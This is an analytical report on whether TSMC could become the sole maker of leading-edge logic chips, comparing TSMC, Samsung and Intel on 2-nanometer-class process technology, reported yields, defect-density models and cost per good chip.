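# Prospects of TSMC becoming the sole supplier of leading-edge logic chips

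## Leading-edge chips, their three makers, and what "sole supplier" means

Leading-edge logic chips are processors built with the newest one or two generations of manufacturing technology, which in 2026 are those the industry labels 3-nanometer and 2-nanometer. They run flagship phones, servers and, increasingly, large AI systems. Three companies make them at scale or are trying to: Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), Samsung Electronics of South Korea, and Intel of the United States. TSMC is so far ahead in volume that customers and governments have begun to ask whether it will become the only supplier. The answer depends largely on what "only supplier" means.

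### From silicon to chip

A logic chip carries out calculations, while a memory chip stores data. Both are made on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimeters across. Grunewald and Phenicie explain in *How AI Chips Are Made* that a chip factory, or fab, coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto it with ultraviolet light, and etches away the material that the pattern leaves exposed. The fab repeats this with different materials to build the transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, and then the layers of metal wiring that connect them. The process takes hundreds of steps. A contaminant or fault in any of them can ruin a chip, so the yield, the share of chips that work, strongly affects cost. A second plant usually cuts the wafer into individual chips, or dies, then tests and packages them.

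A node is a generation of manufacturing process. A foundry makes chips designed by other companies, such as Nvidia and AMD, which own no leading-edge fabs. The foundry gives the designer a kit of rules and data for one node, and the designer draws the chip to fit it. Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer, according to Grunewald and Phenicie. A design drawn for TSMC's rules needs substantial rework before Samsung or Intel can manufacture it, so a customer refused capacity at one foundry cannot take the same files to another.

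Node names are little help in comparing the three companies. They once referred to the length of the transistor's gate. Engineers shrank that length by about 30 percent per generation, which halves a transistor's area (0.7 × 0.7 is roughly 0.5) and so doubles the number that fit in the same space. Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense* describes how the names stopped matching gate lengths in the mid-1990s. For example, transistors at the "130-nanometer" node had 70-nanometer gates, and those at Intel's "22-nanometer" node in 2011 had 26-nanometer gates. Nothing on a 2-nanometer chip measures 2 nanometers, and the distance from one gate to the next is still close to 50 nanometers. In 2021 Intel renamed its whole series of nodes to line up with its competitors' labels. The name of its current node, 18A, suggests 18 angstroms, or 1.8 nanometers. Like TSMC's N2 and Samsung's SF2, it is not a measurement,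 and the smaller number does not make it the better process.

AI accelerators, the processors specialized for training and running large AI models, use recent nodes largely to save electricity. Smaller transistors use less energy per operation, and more of them fit on a die. A single accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and frontier projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). At that scale, a cheap old-node chip can easily cost more over its life than one made on a newer node. *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020) concluded that AI work needs state-of-the-art manufacturing to be affordable as well as fast. The savings from one node to the next remain large. According to TSMC's own figures, N2 uses 25 to 30 percent less power than the 3-nanometer process N3E at the same speed (Sean, *2nm Chips Explained*,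 2026).

AI accelerators have tended to be a node behind phone processors, partly because new processes produce more defects and a small phone die is less likely to contain one than a large die. Nvidia kept its Hopper and Blackwell chips on TSMC's 4-nanometer process and moved to 3 nanometers only with Rubin (TrendForce, 2025). The lag has since shortened. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) found in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that all the main accelerator families were converging on TSMC's 3-nanometer process, N3, in 2026. AMD's MI455X goes further by combining 2-nanometer and 3-nanometer parts, according to TrendForce's *AMD Unveils MI455X Targeting Nvidia Rubin; TSMC 2nm, CoWoS-L Demand Seen Rising* (2026).

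### Transistors, power, light and packaging

Four techniques come up often in comparisons of the three makers. The first is the gate-all-around transistor. In a transistor, a gate switches the current through a channel on and off, and the more of the channel the gate touches, the less current leaks when the transistor is off. In the oldest design, the gate lay on top of a flat channel. From 2011, chipmakers made the channel an upright fin and wrapped the gate around three sides. In a gate-all-around transistor, the channel is a stack of thin silicon sheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet completely. Samsung introduced this design at its 3-nanometer node in 2022, and all three companies use it at the 2-nanometer class, under different trade names.

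A conventional chip carries both signals and power through the metal layers on top, where they share limited space. Backside power delivery moves the power lines to the underside, which frees the top for signals and gives the current a shorter path but adds manufacturing steps on the back of the wafer. Intel built it into 18A. TSMC chose to leave it out of N2 and introduce it with A16, a later member of the 2-nanometer class.

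Extreme-ultraviolet lithography (EUV) makes it practical to print such small features. It uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, compared with 193 for the previous generation of machines, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the EUV machines. Its newer High-NA models gather light over a wider range of angles, so they can print some patterns in one exposure instead of several. Each costs several hundred million dollars, and a chipmaker has to judge whether the saved steps are worth the price. Intel received an early one in 2024.

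Advanced packaging joins several dies into one unit. An accelerator needs very fast access to memory, so manufacturers mount the processor right beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory. TSMC's version, CoWoS, sets them on a large base layer that carries the connections between them. Intel's EMIB uses small silicon bridges only where two dies meet, which avoids the cost of the large base. A customer can buy the die from one firm and the packaging from another. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that tight packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth, and he welcomed EMIB because it would help TSMC sell more wafers. Ordering packaging from Intel can therefore make a customer more dependent on TSMC for logic dies.

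### The three makers

TSMC's *Company Profile* defines the firm's model as an "exclusive focus on manufacturing its customers' products" and reports 534 customers in 2025. TSMC sells no processors or phones of its own, so chip designers can share their plans with it without giving them to a rival.

Samsung's foundry is part of a much larger group that sells phones and is one of three companies that make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Samsung designs the processors for some of its phones and makes them in its own fabs. The group can therefore fund its foundry from other income and give a new node its first product without waiting for an outside order. The drawback is that some of the foundry's most obvious customers compete with Samsung in phones or phone chips.

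Intel mainly makes processors that it designs and sells itself, and its foundry business is an attempt to open its fabs to other companies. According to Manufacturing Dive, chief executive Lip-Bu Tan said that 18A would underpin Intel's own products for the next decade and that the company would add capacity only to meet committed demand from outside customers. Intel is also a TSMC customer. Chiam and colleagues list its Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake PC processors among the products that use N3.

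The last company to leave the leading edge was GlobalFoundries, an American foundry that halted its 7-nanometer process indefinitely in August 2018. IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development* reports that executives had promised at least limited output by the end of that year and that the company had already installed an EUV machine in its New York fab. GlobalFoundries said that too few customers could afford the new node to make it profitable. *And Then There Were Three* (McLellan, 2018) recounts that AMD, which had planned to use GlobalFoundries, moved its future processors to TSMC. The episode shows how one exit can make others more likely, since each new node costs more to develop and the departing firm's customers help pay for a remaining firm's next node.

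### Three meanings of the claim

After that exit, it was correct to say that either three or two companies remained, depending on whether Intel was counted. AnandTech's *GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development* counted only Samsung and TSMC as contract makers, because Intel's foundry work had made so little impact. The claim that TSMC will be the only supplier left is similarly ambiguous and can mean at least three different things.

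TSMC would be the *sole producer* if no other company could make chips on a leading-edge node in volume, even for its own use. It would be the *sole foundry supplier* if no other company sold leading-edge manufacturing to outside customers in meaningful volume. It would be the *sole supplier of AI accelerators* if it alone made the main compute chips used to train and run large AI models, regardless of who made chips for phones and PCs. The table starts with a case where TSMC makes every leading-edge chip and changes one thing at a time.

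| Change | Sole producer | Sole foundry supplier | Sole supplier of AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel makes only its own PC and server processors on 18A | Fails | Stands | Stands |
| Samsung makes 2-nanometer phone chips for outside firms in volume | Fails | Fails | Stands |
| Samsung makes accelerators in volume on an older node | Stands | Stands | Fails |

The first row roughly matches the situation in 2026. Intel has been making its own processors on 18A in volume since late 2025, so TSMC is not the sole producer now and would become one only if its rivals gave up. But Intel's production of its own processors doesn't help an AI company that needs someone to manufacture its design. On November 18, 2026, Tan announced the first outside customer for 18A. The unnamed customer will use an improved version, 18A-P, according to *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026).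 That version entered risk production, the small-batch stage before a process is ready for volume, only in June. The contract may eventually remove Intel from the first row, but it hasn't yet. Samsung does sell to outside customers, but how much is uncertain.

The third row has a partial counterpart too. Nvidia's newest systems pair its TSMC-made Rubin processors with a specialized chip for running models, based on technology from the startup Groq. Samsung makes that chip on a 4-nanometer process. SamMobile (2026) reported in August that it was in full production, with 256 in each rack. Huawei's Ascend accelerators, which come from a separate Chinese manufacturing chain, made up roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025 by Epoch AI's count. The third claim is therefore already false if taken literally. It is accurate to say that TSMC makes nearly all the accelerators available outside China,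 and this looser version is the one that matters to most buyers.

### One company and one place

Leading-edge chip supply is concentrated both in one place and in one company, and reports on this subject often conflate the two. Most of TSMC's fabs are in Taiwan, so an earthquake or a blockade there would stop most of the world's leading-edge output. Dependence on TSMC as a company carries separate risks, wherever its fabs are. It has the power to set prices and decide who gets scarce wafers, and one of its nodes could run into problems.

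In July 2026 TSMC said it was adding three 3-nanometer fabs, one each in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, and that it would build further Arizona fabs for 2 nanometers and below. Those fabs will spread the geographical risk but will not make the market less concentrated in one company. Orders for Samsung's fabs in South Korea or Intel's in Arizona reduce both the geographical risk and the concentration. Neither approach reduces the dependence on ASML, since all three makers buy their EUV machines from it.

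### The test: outside volume over two nodes

From here on, this report measures a supplier by the volume it makes for outside customers over two successive nodes. It counts only outside customers because it follows the second meaning of the claim, the one that matters most to firms without fabs. It counts volume because an announcement commits a company to so little. 박 (2026), in *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?*, pointed out that Intel had disclosed neither the quantity nor the production date for its 18A-P contract, which makes the contract's contribution to revenue impossible to judge. Microsoft agreed the same day to use EMIB for its own chips, but that deal is for packaging and adds no second source of logic.

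One node is too short a record to judge by. Samsung made Nvidia's RTX 3000 graphics chips in 2020, so an observer could reasonably have concluded that Nvidia had two suppliers. Nvidia then moved all its graphics and AI processors to TSMC and returned to Samsung only in 2026, with the Groq chip (SamMobile, 2026). A bad start on one node can also make a supplier look weaker than it turns out to be. According to Chiam and colleagues, the first version of TSMC's N3 had yield problems and cost too much for the density it offered, and customers adopted the process widely only with the revised N3E.

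Lead times support the same conclusion. Wei told analysts in July that choosing a process and bringing it up to volume is "not buying milk from 7-Eleven", and that customers take about five years to go from first working with a technology to full production. He has an interest in making a switch sound hard, but the design work each node requires supports his main point. Wafers shipped in 2026 reflect choices customers made early in the decade, and their current choices will not affect shipments for years.

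The test is hard to apply because Samsung and Intel do not publish how much they make for outside customers at each node, so outsiders have to estimate it, and there is no agreed threshold for "meaningful" volume. A workable standard is whether a large customer turned away by TSMC could get enough wafers elsewhere to launch a product on time. The test is also slow, because TSMC plans volume production of A14, its next full node after N2, for 2028. The record for two nodes starting with the 2-nanometer class will therefore not be complete before about 2029.

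## Process technology: how TSMC, Samsung and Intel compare at 2 nanometers and beyond

All three companies have released technical data on their 2-nanometer-class processes, and reviewers have tested phones and laptops that contain the first chips. On this evidence, TSMC's N2 fits the most transistors into a given area, Intel's 18A is probably the fastest, and Samsung's SF2 trails in both density and speed. The companies differ far less on these measures than in production volume, though volume records for the 2-nanometer class will take years to build up.

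### Current nodes and announced successors

TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to measure them, estimated the densities given below for N2, SF2 and 18A, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared*. The other density figures come from the companies themselves. Most of the dates do too, but those for A16 and 14A come from a Taiwanese press commentary by 陳 (2026), in *三雄爭霸*, and are less certain.

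| Process | Transistor | Power delivery | Density (million transistors per mm², or change) | Status and dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N2 | Gate-all-around | Front | 313 | Volume since late 2025 |
| TSMC A16 | Gate-all-around | Back | Up to 10% above N2P, an improved N2 | Volume between late 2026 and 2027 |
| TSMC A14 | Gate-all-around | Front | Close to 20% above N2 | Risk production 2027, volume 2028 |
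| TSMC A13 | Gate-all-around | Front | Die about 6% smaller than on A14 | Volume 2029 |
| TSMC A12 | Gate-all-around | Back | No figure | Volume 2029 |
| Samsung SF2 | Gate-all-around | Front | 231 | In Samsung phones since early 2026 |
| Samsung SF2P | Gate-all-around | Accounts differ | No figure | Planned for 2026 |
| Samsung SF1.4 | Gate-all-around | Back expected | No figure | Target 2029 |
| Intel 18A | Gate-all-around | Back | 238 | Volume since late 2025 |
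| Intel 18A-P | Gate-all-around | Back | Same as 18A | Risk production since June 2026 |
| Intel 14A | Gate-all-around | Back | No figure | Trial and volume production 2027–2028 |

Samsung's plans are the least clear. In *IEDM 2025*, Jones (2025) expected backside power to arrive with SF2P in 2026, while 陳 wrote in September 2026 that it might not be fully commercial until the 1.4-nanometer generation. In its June 2024 roadmap, Samsung assigned backside power to a separate variant, SF2Z, due in 2027. It originally planned its 1.4-nanometer node for 2027 too, but later moved it to 2029.

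The companies' performance figures are hard to compare because each company measures a new process against its own previous one. At a conference in December 2024, TSMC reported that N2 was 15 percent faster than its 3-nanometer process, with at least 15 percent more chip density. Intel (2026) reports that 18A is 30 percent denser than its predecessor, Intel 3. This larger gain doesn't make 18A denser than N2, because Intel started from a less dense process. The newest conference papers also compare each company's process only with another of its own. Captions from the VLSI Symposium (2026), a leading chip-technology conference, give A16 up to 10 percent more density than N2P on an Arm processor core. Another paper at the VLSI Symposium (2026) reported that 18A-P ran about 9 percent faster than 18A at equal power, on part of an Arm core.

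The papers also contain less than they used to. Jones complained that TSMC's N2 paper gave no transistor dimensions and plotted performance only in relative terms. He measured the bars on one of its graphs and found a 55 percent improvement in power efficiency from 3 to 2 nanometers, whereas TSMC had announced a 30 percent power improvement. The final version of the paper omitted the graph.

### TSMC's A14 and its extensions

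TSMC gave its fullest account of A14 in July 2026. It expects A14 to run 10 to 15 percent faster than N2 at the same power, or use 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed, with close to 20 percent higher chip density. TSMC has defined chip density for a hypothetical chip that is 50 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM (the fast memory built into processors) and 20 percent analog circuits. SRAM and analog circuits now shrink very little from one node to the next. If they didn't shrink at all, the logic would have to become 50 percent denser for chip density to rise 20 percent.

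TSMC also reported close to 90 percent yield for A14 on a 256-megabit SRAM test array. Engineers use such arrays early in development because their regular structure makes defects easy to locate from failed memory cells. According to Jones, N2 averaged more than 80 percent on an array of the same size in late 2024, about a year before volume production. A14 has reached a similar or better level at least 17 months before its planned volume production, which suggests that development is going well. It is much weaker evidence about the yield of a finished product, because at N2's memory density the array would cover only about 7 square millimeters, a small fraction of a phone processor.

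A13 is mainly a shrink of A14. TSMC will reduce the layout by 3 percent in each direction, which saves about 6 percent of the area, and customers can carry over A14 designs. A12 adds backside power. In October 2026 Wei said more customers were taking part in A14's development than in N2's at the same stage, according to the call transcript 张 published in *台积电法说会*.

### How analysts estimate density

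Nobody counts the transistors on a finished chip one by one. Designers assemble logic from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits of uniform height, so an analyst who knows the height of a cell and the distance between gates can calculate how many transistors would fit. A common formula assumes a mixture of 60 percent simple logic gates, with 4 transistors in a width of 3 gate pitches, and 40 percent flip-flops, which store one bit each and have 32 transistors in a width of 19 pitches:

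density = 0.6 × 4 / (3 × P × H) + 0.4 × 32 / (19 × P × H)

P is the gate pitch and H is the cell height. For 18A, Intel (2026) gives a gate pitch of 50 nanometers and cell heights of 160 and 180 nanometers. The formula gives 184 million transistors per square millimeter for the shorter cell and 164 million for the taller one, which designers use where speed matters more.

Both results are well below TechInsights' estimate of 238 million for 18A. Jones explains that TechInsights measured TSMC's N3E and Samsung's 3-nanometer chips and applied the improvements the companies had announced, but used its own estimates of the dimensions for Intel. Estimates for N2 vary similarly. TrendForce's *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density* (2025) relayed an estimate of 236 million, while TechInsights estimates 313 million. Comparing the lower N2 figure with TechInsights' figure for 18A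 would make the two processes appear about equally dense.

The ratio of N2's density to 18A's is more reliable than the absolute numbers. TechInsights' estimates make N2 about 32 percent denser. The figure of 236 million for N2, which appears to come from the formula above, is 28 percent higher than the 184 million for 18A. Both approaches therefore show that N2 has a large advantage in its densest logic cells.

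A real chip never reaches the peak density estimated for its process. Tom's Hardware points out that the estimates cover only high-density cells, while modern processors mix these with larger, faster ones. WikiChip Fuse's *A Look At Intel 4 Process Technology* reports that in its earlier 10-nanometer family, Intel introduced a transistor with a wider gate pitch to gain performance, which cut logic density by a tenth within the same node.

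SRAM narrows the density gap between N2 and 18A further. Lapedus, in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, gives N2's SRAM density as 38.1 megabits per square millimeter, and Wccftech reported the same figure for 18A. That figure includes control circuits, which take up about a fifth of the area. A processor with large caches would therefore gain less from N2's denser logic than the headline figures imply.

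Wiring also contributes to the difference. The formula assumes that cells cover the whole chip, but designers have to leave gaps where there isn't enough room for the connections. Backside power frees some room for them, and Intel reports that this makes blocks of logic 6 to 11 percent smaller. Cell dimensions don't capture this benefit, which narrows N2's lead over 18A but is too small to close it.

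### Backside power

Intel had planned to introduce both gate-all-around transistors and backside power on an earlier node, 20A. 20A never reached full production, according to RCR Wireless' *Research note*, and Intel used an outside manufacturer for the processors planned for it. 18A became the first process to combine the two techniques in volume production.

The main benefit of powering transistors from the back is a steadier voltage. When many transistors switch at once, the voltage reaching them dips, so designers have to run the chip at a higher voltage as a safety margin. Intel measured dips on 18A about a tenth as large as on Intel 3, which powers its transistors from the front. It estimates that the technique allows up to 6 percent more speed or over 15 percent less dynamic power, the power used in switching. The technique also lets Intel print the lowest signal layers with fewer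 masks, which offsets part of the cost of the extra metal on the back.

Heat is the main drawback, because the transistors now sit between two stacks of wiring. 18A-P partly addresses this with better bonding materials and design tools, which Intel says reduce thermal resistance by 20 to 40 percent compared with 18A. The reduction would matter most in AI accelerators and other chips that run hot for long periods.

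TSMC's first plan was similar to Intel's. *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node* (Shilov, 2022) reported that N2 included backside power when TSMC announced the process in June 2022. Moving backside power to A16 allowed TSMC to bring out a simpler N2 first. The split also fits what customers want. Jones had heard that makers of high-performance computing chips were asking for backside power, while phone-chip makers thought it too expensive, so TSMC can sell A16 to the first group and N2 to the second. A16 also connects power directly to the back of each transistor, which Jones expects to permit shorter cells than Intel's method.

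By going first, Intel has gained at least a year of manufacturing experience and possibly the fastest process in the 2-nanometer class. Jones ranks 18A first for performance, N2 second and SF2 third. He estimates performance indirectly, starting from chips that could be compared directly several nodes ago and multiplying by each company's announced gains since then. If one company overstated each gain by 3 percent, the error would grow to about 16 percent after five nodes. Jones says that later chips have confirmed his figures at several points, but Tom's Hardware calls the method debatable. The head start has done less for Intel's foundry business, and in September 2026 Intel was still using 18A mainly for its own products, according to 陳.

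### Samsung's early gate-all-around transistors

Samsung had a longer lead, having introduced gate-all-around transistors in 2022, more than three years before TSMC began volume production of N2. Jones estimates that the change nearly eliminated TSMC's advantage in power consumption at 3 nanometers, where TSMC still used fins. The advantage grew again when TSMC adopted gate-all-around transistors for N2, for which it announced a 30 percent power improvement, while Samsung announced 25 percent for SF2.

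Samsung's products from those years were modest. TechInsights' *Samsung Exynos 2600 (2nm SF2) Process Analysis* (2026) lists a bitcoin-mining chip, a processor for wearable devices and the Exynos 2500 phone processor before the Exynos 2600, Samsung's first 2-nanometer chip. Samsung beat Apple to market with a 2-nanometer phone processor by about half a year, but its 2-nanometer process, SF2, is a smaller advance than the name suggests. Samsung previously called it SF3P, a 3-nanometer name, and TechInsights' *2nm Semiconductor Process Comparison* (2026) describes it as closer to an evolution of Samsung's 3-nanometer process than to a step-change.

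### High-NA lithography

The companies disagree most clearly about High-NA, the newer and more expensive version of EUV lithography. Intel plans to use it at 14A and would be the first company to rely on it for a production node. TSMC plans to wait until 2030, after the first versions of A14, A13 and A12 have entered production.

When an analyst suggested in October that TSMC was falling behind, Wei replied that adopting High-NA later would not put the company at a disadvantage. He said the machines would be mature and cheap enough for volume production by 2030. High-NA machines also expose only half as much area in one step as current EUV machines, so the biggest accelerator dies would need two exposures that line up almost perfectly. Larger masks would remove this limit, and TSMC plans to pursue them in 2031.

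Intel has reason to adopt High-NA EUV early because it began volume production with ordinary EUV about four years after TSMC, a delay that contributed to the loss of its manufacturing lead. If High-NA replaces several exposures with one, 14A could be simpler to make. But if the machines prove slow or unreliable, Intel's next node will depend on them while TSMC sells comparable chips made with familiar equipment. No company has yet sold a High-NA product in volume.

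### Tests of shipped chips

Panther Lake, a laptop processor launched in January 2026, is the first product made on Intel's 18A process. A teardown in TechInsights' *Intel Panther Lake 18A (16th Gen Ultra X7 358H) Transistor Characterization* (2026) confirmed that the commercial chip has backside power and gate-all-around transistors with four stacked sheets.

In Notebookcheck's *Intel Panther Lake Core Ultra X9 388H performance analysis*, Panther Lake, which is made on Intel's new process, was more efficient than Intel's Arrow Lake and AMD's Zen 5 chips. In single-core tests, however, it was slightly less efficient than Intel's Lunar Lake and the processors from Apple and Qualcomm. TSMC makes both Arrow Lake and Lunar Lake, so chip design must account for much of the result.

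Battery tests are even harder to interpret. HotHardware's *Intel Core Ultra X9 388H Review* ranked a Panther Lake laptop behind Lunar Lake and Snapdragon models for minutes of use per watt-hour, but ahead of AMD models. That measurement covers the whole laptop, including the screen, and Intel makes only part of the processor. According to Club386's *Intel Core Ultra Series 3 review*, Intel uses 18A for the part with the CPU cores, while TSMC makes the input-output part and, in the version with the most powerful graphics, the graphics part.

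The most informative comparison for Samsung is between two chips with nearly the same main CPU core. Samsung's Exynos 2600 runs Arm's C1-Ultra at 3.8 gigahertz. MediaTek's Dimensity 9500, which TSMC makes at 3 nanometers, runs a similar version at 4.21 gigahertz, 11 percent faster, according to Android Authority's *Exynos 2600 is back in the Galaxy S26* (2026). The article suggests that Samsung limited the speed to protect yield, since fewer chips pass at a higher required speed. Samsung may also have wanted to save power.

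The Exynos roughly matched Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, another TSMC 3-nanometer chip, when all cores were running. The Snapdragon was 16 percent faster on a single core and 25 percent faster in conventional graphics, but it slowed more in long tests, and the two ended up close. Notebookcheck's *Exynos 2600 is a bright spot for Samsung’s premium smartphones* found the Exynos only slightly less efficient in graphics, but in a CPU test that Wccftech reported, it peaked at 30 watts against the Snapdragon's 21 for almost the same score. The Exynos has ten cores to the Snapdragon's eight, and TrendForce noted that its core layout might explain some of the extra power. Even so, a 2-nanometer chip that struggles to match 3-nanometer rivals suggests that SF2 is some way behind N2.

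Apple's A20 Pro, released in September 2026, is the first widely tested phone chip made on N2. It scored about 25 percent higher than the A19 Pro in a leaked benchmark, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple’s new A20 Pro smartphone chip around 25% faster than its predecessor*. *A20 Pro vs A19 Pro Benchmarks* (Sokolovsky, 2026) attributes the gain to a 16 percent higher clock speed (4.93 gigahertz, up from 4.26), larger caches and 50 percent more memory bandwidth. Of these, only the higher clock speed could plausibly come from the new process, and Apple may have achieved it partly by letting the chip use more power. Herbrich's *Test Apple iPhone 18 Pro* praises the chip's performance but finds the phone's cooling less efficient than the previous year's.

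### The same design at two foundries

The best way to compare processes alone is to make the same chip at two foundries. Companies rarely do this because the design has to be reworked for the second foundry. Apple did it in 2015 with the A9 phone processor, using Samsung's 14-nanometer and TSMC's 16-nanometer processes. Samsung was TSMC's equal at that point. Jones reports that the two versions performed identically and that Samsung's used slightly less power, perhaps because Apple had designed the chip for Samsung first.

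In May 2022, Qualcomm announced the Snapdragon 8+ Gen 1, made on TSMC's 4-nanometer process. Its design was very similar to that of the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, which Samsung made on its own 4-nanometer process, and it used the same types of CPU core. Qualcomm advertised speeds about 10 percent higher and power efficiency about 30 percent better for both the CPU and the graphics processor. These are Qualcomm's own figures, and its engineers had extra months to refine the layout, but a gain of that size within one product generation is hard to explain without the change of foundry.

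The 2022 comparison doesn't show how Samsung's SF2 performs against TSMC's N2, because both 2022 processes used the older fin transistors. A direct comparison would require a company to sell the same 2-nanometer chip design made by both foundries.

### Why good specifications don't settle supply

Design data and tests show that Intel and Samsung can both make competitive 2-nanometer-class chips. But a review can be based on one working phone, and a conference paper on a few good wafers, so neither shows how many chips were discarded or how many more the factory could supply to an outside customer.

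In early 2025 it was widely reported that TSMC would charge $30,000 for an N2 wafer. Jones estimated that high-volume customers paid less than $20,000 for a 3-nanometer wafer. At the reported price, they would pay over 50 percent more for about 15 percent more density, or at least 30 percent more per transistor. He doubted that the average price would be that high, but thought that if it were, customers would have good reason to try Intel and Samsung.

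Demand for TSMC's N2 process remained strong in 2026, even though Intel's process may be faster and Samsung had a 2-nanometer phone chip on sale first. By July, TechInsights was reporting lead times of more than a year at TSMC. TSMC's 2-nanometer processes rose from 3 percent of its wafer revenue in the second quarter to 8 percent in the third, and the company expects annual capacity for the N2 family to more than double in 2027.

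## Yields: what the reported figures show

TSMC, Samsung and Intel do not publish current yields for named 2-nanometer-class products. Executives occasionally mention a number, and analysts and journalists circulate others, usually without giving the size of the chip or what counts as a working one. Most of these figures put TSMC ahead of Samsung, with Intel somewhere between them or level with TSMC. The size of the gaps is much less certain, and it matters because a modest difference in defects can make a large AI chip several times as expensive.

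### From defects to yield

Yield, the share of chips that work, depends on chip size as well as the process. Engineers therefore also track defect density, the average number of defects per square centimeter that make a chip fail, to compare chips of different sizes.

The simplest model assumes that defects land at random. If a chip has an area of A square centimeters and the process has a defect density of D, the average chip contains A × D defects. Imagine dividing the chip into n tiny squares. Each has a probability of about AD/n of containing a defect, and the chip works only if every square is clean, which has a probability of (1 − AD/n)^n. As n grows, this approaches an exponential:

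Y = exp(−A × D)

Two figures from 2026 illustrate how strongly chip area affects yield. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* put the yield of Samsung's 2-nanometer process near 55 percent. In November, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said that 18A's yield was "now at 70%" (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). Neither figure came with a chip size. If both described a chip of 1 square centimeter, about the size of a phone processor, they would imply 0.60 defects per square centimeter at Samsung and 0.36 at Intel. An AI chip of 8 square centimeters, close to the largest that an EUV machine can print in one exposure, would then yield about 0.8 percent at Samsung and 5.8 percent at Intel. Intel's yield would be 1.3 times Samsung's on the small chip and 7 times Samsung's on the large one.

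Real defects tend to cluster, for example along a scratch. Several of them then ruin the same chip and leave others untouched, so large chips do better than the exponential model predicts. The main refinement, the negative binomial model, allows for this:

Y = (1 + AD/α)^(−α)

A small α means strong clustering, and with a very large α the formula approaches the exponential. With α set at 2, a 55 percent yield on the small chip implies 0.70 defects per square centimeter and a yield of about 7 percent on the 8-square-centimeter chip. A 70 percent yield on the small chip implies 0.39 defects per square centimeter and a yield of about 15 percent on the larger one.

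Manufacturers use several models to calculate yield from defect density, according to TechPowerUp, so published yields can differ for the same defect density. For a chip of 8 square centimeters and a density of 0.4 defects per square centimeter, Tom's Hardware's *Gelsinger fires back at recent stories about 18A's poor yields* gives a yield of around 9 percent, while the exponential model gives 4 percent. The higher figure matches Murphy's model, an older formula that assumes defect density varies across the wafer.

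### Spare circuits, cheaper versions and chiplets

All these calculations count only perfect chips, but designers have several ways to sell imperfect ones. An AI accelerator contains many copies of the same core, so the designer can include more cores than the product needs and switch off any that fail. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia and Broadcom, which designs AI chips for other companies, build in a lot of this redundancy.

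In a hypothetical 8-square-centimeter chip, 1 square centimeter of circuits must work perfectly, and the rest holds 70 identical cores. The company sells any chip with at least 63 good cores. At 0.60 defects per square centimeter, about 6 percent of cores fail. The average chip then has four bad cores, and 95 percent of chips have no more than the seven allowed. The area without spares works in 55 percent of chips, so about 52 percent of chips can be sold, compared with 0.8 percent if every core had to work. At 0.36 defects per square centimeter, spares raise the share from 5.8 to 70 percent. They also bring the ratio between the two processes' yields back down to 1.3.

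A company can also sell chips with too many bad cores as cheaper models. How many it can sell depends on demand, so in a shortage the share of its chips that it sells can rise without any improvement in the fab. According to SemiWiki, Intel was selling dies below its usual standard in 2026 because customers wanted so many server processors.

A third approach is to divide the design into chiplets, small dies that the manufacturer joins in one package. Suppose the 8-square-centimeter chip becomes eight dies of 1 square centimeter, each with a 55 percent yield. If the manufacturer tests the dies and discards the bad ones, it needs about 15 square centimeters of silicon for each complete set. It would need about 950 square centimeters, more than a whole wafer, to get one perfect large die at the same defect density. The saving comes from testing before assembly, because a package of eight untested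 dies would work only 0.8 percent of the time, the same as the large die.

The connections between chiplets take up area, and a packaging fault can waste several good dies. But chiplets let a company use a new process for a small part of a product, as Intel does with 18A in Panther Lake. A good yield on a part that small is weak evidence that Intel could make a large accelerator die.

### What a good chip costs

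Customers often pay for whole wafers, so a bad chip costs them as much as a good one:

cost per good chip = wafer price / (chips per wafer × yield)

In September 2026, 陳 put the price of an N2 wafer above $30,000. By the same account, Samsung generally charges 20 to 30 percent less than TSMC, and what Intel charges outside customers for 18A falls between the two. Jones doubted that TSMC's customers would pay $30,000 on average, but the comparison depends more on the ratio between prices than on their level. A 300-millimeter wafer holds about 640 chips of 1 square centimeter, not counting partial chips at the edge. The yields in the table are assumptions based on the reported figures, and the 10 percent discount for Intel is illustrative.

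| Wafer | Price | Assumed yield | Good chips | Cost per good chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N2 | $30,000 | 70% | 448 | $67 |
| Samsung SF2, 30% discount | $21,000 | 55% | 352 | $60 |
| Samsung SF2, 20% discount | $24,000 | 55% | 352 | $68 |
| Samsung SF2, 30% discount | $21,000 | 45% | 288 | $73 |
| Intel 18A, 10% discount | $27,000 | 70% | 448 | $60 |
| Intel 18A, 10% discount | $27,000 | 60% | 384 | $70 |

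A cheaper wafer lowers the cost of each working chip only if the percentage discount is larger than the percentage shortfall in yield. A yield of 55 percent is 21 percent lower than one of 70 percent, so a 20 percent discount would not quite offset the difference.

The discount Samsung needs to offset a lower yield grows with the size of the chip. Suppose TSMC had 0.36 defects per square centimeter and Samsung 0.60. In the exponential model, a 20 percent discount would pay off only for chips smaller than about 0.9 square centimeters, and a 30 percent discount only for chips up to about 1.5. Samsung's lower prices are therefore a better reason to use it for phone processors than for large AI dies, unless the AI design has plenty of spare circuits.

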